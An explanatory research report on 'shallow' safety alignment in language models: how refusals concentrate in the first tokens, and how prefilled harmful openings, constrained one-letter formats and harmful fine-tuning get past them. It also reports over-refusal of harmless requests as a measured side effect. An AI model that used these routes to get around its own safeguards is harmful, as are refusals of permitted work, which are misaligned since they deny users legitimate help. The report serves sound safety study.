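# Why refusal depends on output length, and whether deliberation before answering repairs it

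## How a language model is trained to refuse

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers further train the models behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests, such as those for help with a burglary or with building a weapon. The refusal is normally a sentence or two of prose at the very start of the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" as the typical wording.

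Some requests leave no room for such a sentence. Suppose a user writes that his neighbour is away and that he means to get into her house and take her jewellery. He might go on in any of these ways:

- How do I get through the locked back door?
- Which of these four tools would get me through the locked back door fastest? Reply with A, B, C or D and nothing else.
- The same lettered question, but put to a model that writes several hundred words of reasoning, hidden from the user, before it gives its letter.

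Every version of the request has the same purpose, though a one-letter answer contains less help than a page of instructions would. We still have reason to expect the model to treat the versions differently, because an apology fits naturally at the start of an answer to the open question but not in a one-letter answer. Hidden reasoning lets the model write that the request concerns a burglary before it chooses a letter.

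### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, software picks one, and the model runs again with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models, sets out for text in general. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens:

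$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, so early tokens influence later ones. After "I'm sorry, but I", the token "can't" is very likely and a list of tools is not. A 300-token refusal has 300 factors, while the answer "B" has one, plus another for the token that marks the end. The model has written nothing before "B" that could influence it.

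A short answer does not mean that the model has computed nothing. It processes the entire prompt through all its layers before it emits the first token, and the harm in the request may register there. What the short answer lacks is intermediate text. If the model writes reasoning $r$ before its answer $a$, the probability of the answer becomes an average over the reasoning it might have written:

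$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Reasoning affects the outcome only to the extent that $P(a \mid x, r)$ changes with $r$. If the model is about equally likely to answer with a given letter whatever it writes first, the reasoning has little effect on the answer.

### Teaching the refusal

A model trained only on general text does not behave like an assistant. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 and then continues with unrelated fragments of web text. Developers turn such a model into a chat model in several stages, two of which matter most for refusals.

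In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with model answers and adjust the network to make those answers more probable. For safety they mix ordinary examples with harmful prompts whose "correct" answer is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad \mathcal{D} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{general}} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$$

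Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers rather than prompts.

These training sets can be very repetitive. For one experiment, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used 80 harmful requests and only eight short refusals in rotation, so each refusal answered ten requests, alongside 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. Refusals in larger sets vary more, but mostly after the first sentence. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the answers in a widely used safety dataset into a refusal statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the particular request. In most of the refusals they examined, the statement came first.

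Preference training works on whole answers. Annotators, or another model in their place, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt $x$. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$, so that the scores reproduce these choices. In the usual version, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model towards answers that score well.

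The scoring instructions determine what counts as a good refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's instructions in unusual detail. For requests that call for a "hard refusal", the ideal answer briefly apologises and says that the model can't comply, with little else. The paper's simplified scoring rule gives such an answer 7 points, takes off one for each fault such as judgemental language, and gives 1 to any answer with disallowed content. In the actual method, a second model estimates the probability that statements such as "the response contains a short apology" are true, and a weighted sum of those probabilities goes into the reward.

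The training examples of refusals share their first words across very different requests, and the reward reinforces the same apology each time, so we would expect refusals to start alike. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that models do begin most refusals with a few phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". In this report, *refusal opening* means these stock first words.

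Some developers have moved on from training models to refuse with a bare apology. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning and preference training with a method that trains on chains of reasoning that justify the safety decision. OpenAI's deliberative alignment is similar, and teaches a model to reason over written safety rules before it answers. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI also changed what it rewards. Yuan and colleagues score each final answer for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1, and use the product $h \cdot s$ as the reward. An unsafe answer with $s = 0$ gets a reward of zero however useful it is, while a refusal gets a higher reward if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. Such a refusal is longer than an apology, and neither fits in a one-letter answer.

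### Controlling how an answer begins and what form it takes

*Prefilling* means fixing the first tokens of a model's answer and letting the model continue from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a page of advice for software developers, recommended it for skipping a preamble, forcing a data format, and keeping a role-play character consistent. Prefilling also lets researchers separate the opening of an answer from the rest, by supplying a refusal or some other opening and observing what follows. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of agent software, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose network is free to download, can still prefill it.

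*Constrained decoding* controls the form of the answer. Before each token is chosen, software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes, and rescales the rest. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, a permitted token $v$ gets the new probability

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)}$$

In an invented example using the burglar's multiple-choice question, the model gives a 90% probability to "I", the start of "I'm sorry", and 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% to A, B, C and D. If a mask permits only the letters, their probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the output no longer shows that the model had a 90% chance of refusing. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking token by token can also change the relative probabilities of the valid answers the model would have given without a mask, because the mask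 checks only whether the next token is legal and ignores how probable a legal ending is after it.

Telling a model to reply with one letter restricts it less than a mask does, because the model can still break the format and write "I can't help with that". The distinction matters in practice because, as Lambert notes, commercial systems often use constrained decoding when a model fills in a *tool call*, the structured command by which it operates other software.

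*Chain of thought* is step-by-step text that a model writes on the way to an answer. It began as a prompting trick, with a line such as "Let's think step by step". *Reasoning models* are trained to do this by default, writing a long trace between special markers before the final answer. Here, *deliberation* means text before the answer that can change the answer, so a trace that can't change it isn't deliberation, even if it looks like it.

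### Comparing models and reading their internals

Several of the experiments on refusal compare two probability distributions, for instance those of a model before and after safety training. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. If the trained model begins its answer with "I" 90% of the time and the untrained one 10% of the time, and all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence at that position is about 1.76 (with natural logarithms). Researchers can compute it at each token to find where training changed the model. It also measures how much a mask distorts the model's distribution. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that this distortion is large when the permitted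 tokens had little probability before masking. In the burglar example, those tokens had a total probability of 10%, so the divergence of the masked distribution from the original is $\log(1/0.10)$, or about 2.3.

Other methods use activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect some property from them. A linear probe computes $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the activation and $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. A researcher might train one on the activations for 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, then test how well it classifies new ones. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

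An *activation direction* is a line through the space of activations along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one for harmfulness is to subtract the average activation over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. A researcher can then read the direction, by measuring how far a new activation lies along it, or steer with it, by adding it to the activations during generation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats reading and steering as separate tests, which is wise because a probe, the tool used for reading, can succeed for the wrong reason. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Marks and Tegmark's warning that probes for truth might be picking up features that merely go along with truth in the training data. A harm probe might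 likewise have learned alarming vocabulary. Steering is evidence that a direction affects behaviour, which accurate reading alone does not show.

### Counting refusals

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given test condition. Qi and colleagues use this term only for tests with an adversary and otherwise call it the "harmfulness rate", but they calculate both the same way. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

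Developers publish similar figures. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts for which the answer did not facilitate the harm, and an over-refusal rate. Where users can switch a model's reasoning on or off, the company pools results from the two settings, so readers cannot tell from those figures what the reasoning contributes.

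The crudest way to decide whether an answer is a refusal is to search it for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists twelve, including "I apologize" and "As an AI", and counts an answer as a refusal if any of them appears anywhere in it. This method misses refusals worded differently, such as the implicit ones in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), where the reader has to infer that the model is declining. It also fails completely when the answer format is too short to contain a stock phrase, such as a single letter "B".

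Most researchers therefore have another language model, the *judge*, assess the answers. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used four specialised classifiers. When they needed a yes or no, they counted a refusal only if three of the four agreed. Kim and Kim found that a judge given lenient instructions accepted answers that partly refused or evaded harmless questions. Stricter instructions raised agreement with human raters from 0.48 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

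Judges do worst on the odd text that adversarial prompts produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on such text, using a five-level scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. One remedy is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. If a judge flags 60 answers in 100 and people confirm half of them, the corrected rate is 30%. A fixed-format answer, such as a multiple-choice letter, is easier to score because the experimenter can decide in advance which letters count as harmful, but it is harder to interpret because a wrong letter might come from caution, ignorance or luck.

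### What varies, and what there is to find out

The burglar's open-ended question and his multiple-choice question differ in more than answer length. Three things can vary independently: how long the answer may be, which answers the format permits, and how much room the model has to reason beforehand. The relevant feature of the format is whether it includes a *refusal option*, meaning any permitted output by which the model can decline. The table covers cases where software enforces the format.

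| Task | Length of answer | Refusal option | Reasoning beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | free | yes, in prose | no |
| A, B, C or D | one letter | no | no |
| A, B, C, D, or E for "I decline" | one letter | yes | no |
| A long form with number fields only | hundreds of tokens | no | no |
| A, B, C or D after hidden reasoning | one letter | no | yes |

If a model refuses the open question but answers the lettered one, the cause could be either the shorter answer or the missing option to refuse. Adding that option as the letter E separates the two explanations. In the last row, the model cannot refuse if every permitted answer picks a tool, however clearly its reasoning identifies a burglary. The reasoning can then change only which letter the model picks.

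The subject raises three main questions. The first is whether safety training acts mainly on the opening of a refusal. If it does, formats that exclude this opening should draw harmful answers from models that refuse the same request in conversation.

A model that cannot begin with its usual refusal opening may still have *harm recognition*, meaning that it represents or states that a request is harmful. If it picks a tool for a burglar, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it but had no trained way to act on it. These failures need different fixes, and the attack success rate alone cannot distinguish them.

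A fall in harmful answers after reasoning would be encouraging but not conclusive evidence that deliberation repairs the gap. The model may have begun to refuse more requests of every kind, which would show up in the over-refusal rate. Or the choice to refuse or comply may have been settled before the reasoning began, in which case changing the reasoning or cutting it short should make little difference to the answer.

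## The claim that safety training changes mainly the first few words

In June 2024 Qi and colleagues proposed that several known ways of getting past a model's refusals all work because safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer. They compare the trained model with its *base model*, the version before developers teach it to chat and refuse. They use "shallow safety alignment", shortened here to *shallow alignment*, to mean that training has changed the base model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of the answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

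An extreme case from their paper makes the worry concrete. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to the request $x$, and $h_1$ its first token. Then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training could push the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The model would then never produce $h$ by itself, and it would pass an ordinary safety test. But if anything else supplied $h_1$, the model would produce the rest with certainty. Deep alignment, by contrast, would keep the second factor low too, however much of $h$ had already been written.

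### The diagnostic experiments of 2024

Qi and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-7B from Meta and Gemma-7B from Google, two small open-weight models, each with a base and a chat version. Their test set, HEx-PHI, has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's chat version wrote "I am unable" in 96.7%.

They then prefilled refusal openings in the responses of the base models, which have had no safety training. Without an opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Each of five openings lowered that rate, to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked much better than "I apologize", presumably because an apology alone can still lead into an answer. Ordinary text contains many refusals, and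 few of them go on to grant the request, so a base model has already learned how a refusal continues.

To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers on which to compare them. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write one for each instruction. At each position $k$ in these answers they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

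where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the base model and $y_{<k}$ the harmful answer up to that point. For both model families the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Once several tokens of a harmful answer are in place, in other words, the chat model predicts the next one much as the base model would.

If safety training changes mainly the first few words, a chat model that starts on a harmful answer should tend to continue it. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the first tokens of harmful answers, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens and 51.5% with ten.

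"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" also examines how fine-tuning removes a chat model's safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. A further experiment penalised changes at the first five tokens heavily and later changes only lightly. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 88.9% without the penalty and 4.6% with it. This is the paper's best evidence that the opening tokens have a causal role, because the experiment intervened on them instead of only measuring them.

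### The argument and its gap

People often draw a strong conclusion from these results, which we can set out like this:

1. If an answer starts with a refusal opening, the rest of it will be a refusal.
2. Safety training changes mainly how likely such openings are.
3. So a model that cannot use its refusal opening loses its safety.

The conclusion, which matters a great deal for one-letter answers and tool calls, does not follow from the premises. The first premise makes the opening sufficient for a refusal, but the conclusion depends on its being necessary. The word "mainly" in the second premise also allows for other changes, which might keep the model safe without its opening.

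A formula from a later paper helps to show which quantity each experiment measures. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of an answer into an opening $c$ and a continuation $y$:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Prefilling a base model with "I cannot" tests how it continues when the opening $c$ is a refusal. The second premise concerns $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of an opening given the prompt $x$. But the conclusion concerns what follows other openings, as well as answers so short that nothing follows $c$.

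### A refusal opening is enough, even for harmless requests

The first premise has held up on newer models. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which presents a method for transferring safety from one model to another, includes a baseline that forces Llama-3.1-8B to begin its responses with a refusal. This crude baseline scored 99.0% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only 74.5% on the more varied Sorry-Bench. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 10.0% to 29.0% on one benchmark and from 11.0% to 23.7% on another.

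Wang and colleagues saw a more drastic version of this in Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. They tested the base model on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. When they prefilled the model's response with "I'm sorry", it refused nearly all the unsafe requests and 89.1% of the safe ones.

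Safety training most needs to teach a model when to refuse, and a prefilled opening settles that in advance. A well-trained model has to make "I'm sorry" likely for a burglar and unlikely for a homeowner who has locked himself out. That choice appears at the first token, but the model may have done a lot of computation to reach it. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on each of seven models' activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. The probes predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. In one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" became the top candidate for its position in the answer only at layer 22 or 23 of 28. Howard and colleagues caution that this tracing does not identify where the model decides. But it does show that "shallow" describes where the refusal appears in the answer and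 is a poor guide to how much processing produced it.

### How far into the answer the training reaches

The second premise is harder to assess than the 2024 curve suggests. The divergence between a chat model and its base model reflects all the training in between, including training in conversational format and tone, so it does not isolate the effect of safety training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports a pattern in Llama 3 models that agrees with the curve. But the tokens that the base model still favoured more than the chat model did included harmless ones, which the paper takes as a sign that safety training also affects style and structure.

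Training for purposes other than safety can also have its largest effect at the start of a response. When Wang and colleagues compared Olmo-3-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, the divergence again peaked within the first two tokens. The training had made the model much more likely to open with words that lead into careful working. Perhaps many kinds of training act largely by choosing among things the base model can already do, and that choice happens in the opening words.

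Some evidence suggests that safety is more concentrated at the start of an answer than other goals are. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes a method that corrects a model only where its next-token prediction is very uncertain. These points were mostly near the beginning of answers to harmful requests but more evenly spread in answers to ordinary instructions. For standard training methods, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the early concentration from the size of the training gradients.

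Even so, "mainly the first few tokens" can hide a sizeable effect later on. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely training makes each token $y_t$ of an unsafe answer:

$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{P_{\text{before}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{after}}(y_t)}$$

Here $P_{\text{before}}$ and $P_{\text{after}}$ are the token's probabilities without and with the safety training, given the request and the answer so far.

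The paper's baseline training already gave an average of 3.3 at positions 20 to 100. With natural logarithms, that means the probability typically fell by a factor of about 27. Training in stages raised the average to 9.0.

This is compatible with a low KL divergence at the same positions, because the divergence weights each token by its probability in the trained model, so it gives little weight to tokens that training has made rare. Suppose training cuts an unsafe token's probability from 3% to 0.1% and scales up the other tokens' probabilities proportionally. The unsafe token is now 30 times less likely, which gives $\delta = 3.4$, but the KL divergence is only about 0.03. Training may therefore have changed the later tokens even if the KL curve looks flat after the tenth token.

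How the divergence from the base model varies over an answer also depends on the training method. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that the divergence stays high throughout answers to safety prompts but low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it decides, and the divergence spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

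*ShallowDefend* nevertheless describes the alignment of current models in general as known to be shallow, citing Qi and colleagues' paper. This is an extrapolation for the leading commercial models. Drawing the curve requires the base model's probabilities, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish for their flagship models, so outsiders cannot check whether the 2024 pattern still holds in them.

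### Refusals without the usual opening

If safety depended on the stock opening words, models should rarely refuse without them. Howard and colleagues collected 8,512 refusals from seven open-weight models, including fairly recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and three sizes of Gemma 4, with reasoning switched off in the newer ones. They then ran a detector for known refusal openings, partly tuned to each model. It missed 715 of the refusals, or 8.4%. Most of those began by deflecting, objecting to the request, or refusing in words that were not on the detector's list.

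Only 31 of the 8,512 refusals came after the model had begun as if to comply. So when newer models refuse, they still nearly always do so in the first sentence, though the experiment cut answers off at 128 tokens and would have missed any switch between complying and refusing after that.

Raising a model's *temperature* setting makes its output more random by flattening the probabilities before each token is picked. In the same paper, Howard and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests that it refuses when it always picks its most likely token. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of answers with a recognised refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but the share of coherent answers that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the answers that lost the usual opening still declined in other words, for example by pointing out that breaking into a house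 is illegal.

Kim and Kim went further and removed the refusal statement from the training data. They fine-tuned base models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In different versions of the data, the answers to the harmful requests contained only a refusal statement, only a rationale, or both. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell holds figures from two benchmarks, and the last column uses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

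| Safety answers in the training data | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Statement, then rationale | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Rationale, with the statement at the end | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% |
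| Rationale only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |

The model trained without any refusal statement was about as safe and answered many more harmless questions. The 6% in the last row is a small loss of safety, and Mistral showed a similar one (4% and 6%, compared with 1% and 0% with the statement first). When Kim and Kim had GPT-5.1 judge the answers instead, the two kinds of training differed by at most three percentage points, and neither was consistently safer. On four sets of adversarial requests, the Llama model trained on rationales alone fulfilled 20% on average, compared with 21% for training on statements and rationales together and 25% for statements alone.

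The polite opening "Thank you for asking!" contains no refusal, yet it reduced how often the model answered harmless questions nearly as much as an apology did. Kim and Kim argue that when all the safety examples share a fixed opening, the model can learn to associate that opening with superficial features of a request, such as an alarming verb. They tested this by adding the refusal statement only to training answers for requests that contained one chosen keyword. With "shoot" as the keyword, the model's rate of answering harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, while its rate for harmless "kill" questions hardly changed.

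Most of the benefit of rationales remained when Kim and Kim cut them to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, so length does not account for their advantage. The pattern also held in models of up to 72 billion parameters. But the experimenters trained all of these models themselves, starting from 2024 base models and using a few hundred safety examples, and a commercial safety pipeline is much larger.

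Training data therefore doesn't need to contain refusal openings for a model to behave safely in conversation. The resulting safety may not be any deeper, though, because a model trained on rationales might start its reply to a harmful request with "It is highly illegal and dangerous", which makes a harmful continuation unlikely just as a refusal opening does.

### Two openings that begin with "Okay"

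Wang and colleagues' October 2026 study offers evidence for both sides. Besides "I'm sorry", they gave the Olmo-3-7B base model two versions of the opening "Okay". One starts a new paragraph after a full stop, and the other continues on the same line and is followed by a comma. The model answered each XSTest request eight times, and a classifier marked every answer separately for refusal and for harmful content.

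| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful answers to unsafe requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "Okay" in a new paragraph | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| "Okay," on the same line | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |

Changing the punctuation and spacing of the opening raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.2% to 42.4%, which shows how much the first tokens can matter. The safer opening contains no refusal and, if anything, sounds like agreement. Yet it led to more refusals of unsafe requests than no opening at all, and slightly fewer refusals of safe ones.

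The explanation appears to be what usually follows each opening in the training data. Late in the base model's training, its developers included many synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues showed that such associations can be arbitrary by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout those examples and training the model on the result. When they supplied "Chicken" as the start of a new paragraph, this model scored 37.2% on a mathematics test, while a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% with the same opening.

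On the safety prompts, the new-paragraph "Okay" also led the model to reason. In one sample, it restated an unsafe request, called it "a serious and illegal question", and then refused. These answers averaged about 600 tokens, against 140 for the other "Okay". The low rate of harmful answers is therefore probably due more to the text after the opening than to the opening itself, and a format that cut the answer off after one word would lose that benefit.

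The result does not hold for every model. In two Qwen3 base models, the new-paragraph "Okay" lowered refusals of unsafe requests, while "I'm sorry" and "Sure" had much the same effects as in Olmo. The Olmo model is also a base model, so its refusals here come from text in its general training data, such as documents containing "I cannot" or "As an AI". The study does not show how a current chat model would respond to either "Okay".

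### Prefilled text and one-letter answers

The usual evidence for the argument's conclusion is prefilling. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that every recent open-weight model it tested was still susceptible. But Qi and colleagues' own figures do not show that safety disappears after the first few words. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty, so even with forty tokens of a harmful answer already written, the judge did not count 43% of the results as harmful.

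The Llama base model, with no safety training and no prefilling, gave harmful answers only 68.6% of the time, so we should not read that 43% as deep safety. The two conditions are not strictly comparable, but the results suggest that prefilling removed most, though perhaps not all, of what safety training had added.

A model that has begun a harmful answer keeps some ability to refuse, but that ability is tied to the point where an answer begins. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a defence that inserts the marker for the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, which can trigger a refusal there.

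Unlike a request for a short answer, prefilling places harmful text in the model's own answer, and language models tend to continue text in the way it has begun. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that the tendency to continue harmful text is largely ordinary text continuation, since a model without safety training shows it too. The prefilling curve therefore measures what the model does after a harmful opening, whereas the burglar's request for A, B, C or D only prevents it from writing its usual one.

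The divergence curve is also a poor guide to one-letter answers. Such an answer sits at the first position, where training changes the model most, but that change doesn't make the answer safer if it only moved probability from the letters to other words. In the earlier invented example, the chat model gives 90% to "I" and 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% to the four letters. Suppose its base model gave "I" only 10% and the letters 36%, 27%, 18% and 9%. The divergence between the two models at this position is about 1.76, which is large. If software permits only the letters, both models give them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the divergence is zero, because safety training in this example only raised the probability of "I", which the format excludes.

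Training might instead have lowered the probability of the most useful burglary tool relative to the other three, in which case some protection would remain after the mask. Both cases can produce the same high peak at the start of the curve. An experimenter has to restrict the format and check which letters the model picks to tell them apart.

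## Why training concentrates on the opening, and attempts to extend it

Developers train a model on whole refusals, which can run to hundreds of tokens. The supervised fine-tuning objective weights every token equally, so it is not obvious why training mainly affects the first few. Researchers' attempts to repair this help show which of the available explanations is closer to the truth.

### Expected tokens produce little learning signal

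One explanation, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, starts from the way text constrains its own continuation. After "I'm sorry, but I can't help with", even a base model has a good idea of what comes next. The paper defines *autoregressive consistency* as the limiting case, in which the base model becomes almost certain of the next token once enough of the answer is in place. Formally, for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$ in the training data and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

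$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \qquad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Near-certain tokens teach a model little because of the way it computes probabilities. The network gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training tries to raise the log-probability of the correct token $c$, and the derivatives are simple:

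$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_c} = 1 - p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad (i \neq c)$$

Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of its answer to the burglar's question. If the training answer begins with "I", the derivative for that token is 0.98, so training raises its logit sharply. A few tokens later, after "I'm sorry, but I", the model gives "can't" a probability of 0.99, so the derivative is 0.01, about a hundredth as large.

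The paper turns this into a general bound. Let $A$ be the table of derivatives $\partial p_j / \partial z_i$, which records how much each probability responds to each logit, and let $\|A\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. All the eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, so squaring them cannot increase their sum, and

$$\|A\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(A^2) \le \operatorname{tr}(A) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \le 1 - p_c^2 < 2\epsilon$$

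whenever the correct token has a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. The network's weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights, the gradient of a late token's log-probability is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ this is about $0.14\,C$, and it shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain.

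The same bound applies to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common preference-training method that learns directly from pairs of answers, without a reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred refusal and lowers that of the rejected harmful answer. But if the base model assigns a probability near 1 to the later tokens of a harmful answer, those tokens also have tiny gradients, so their probabilities are hard to lower as well as to raise.

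### How far the theorem reaches

The paper's main theorem extends this from one training step to many. Each step barely changes the model's predictions for late tokens. Those predictions stay nearly certain, so the next step barely changes them either. The trained model therefore differs from the base model mainly before position $t_c$, which matches the divergence curve Qi and colleagues measured in 2024.

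The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes a limit on how far training moves the weights in total, so it does not rule out deeper changes from longer or more forceful training. It also assumes that each next token is nearly certain, which is not true of real refusals. The paper measured next-token probabilities for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5.

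At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is uninformative, because it reduces to $\|A\|_F^2 < 1$, which is true of any set of probabilities. The simple derivative is no longer small either. If $p$ averages 0.5 over the late tokens, so does $1 - p$, which is about half the value for the surprising "I" rather than a hundredth of it. The paper therefore presents the measurement as support for a weaker version of its assumption.

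The softer version is still plausible. Much of the uncertainty late in a refusal concerns wording, such as whether to call burglary "illegal" or "against the law". Training on those tokens can produce sizeable gradients that teach the model how to phrase a refusal without making it more likely to refuse.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* attributes this concentration to position itself. It argues that early tokens get a stronger training signal because every later token depends on them, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. Safety training therefore starts to change the model's preferences throughout the answer but does not complete the change at later positions, which the paper calls *incomplete learning*. The paper measures this by counting *base-favoured tokens*, which the base model still gives a higher probability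 than the chat model does. Among the tokens examined at each position, about 45 were base-favoured early in harmful contexts and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts.

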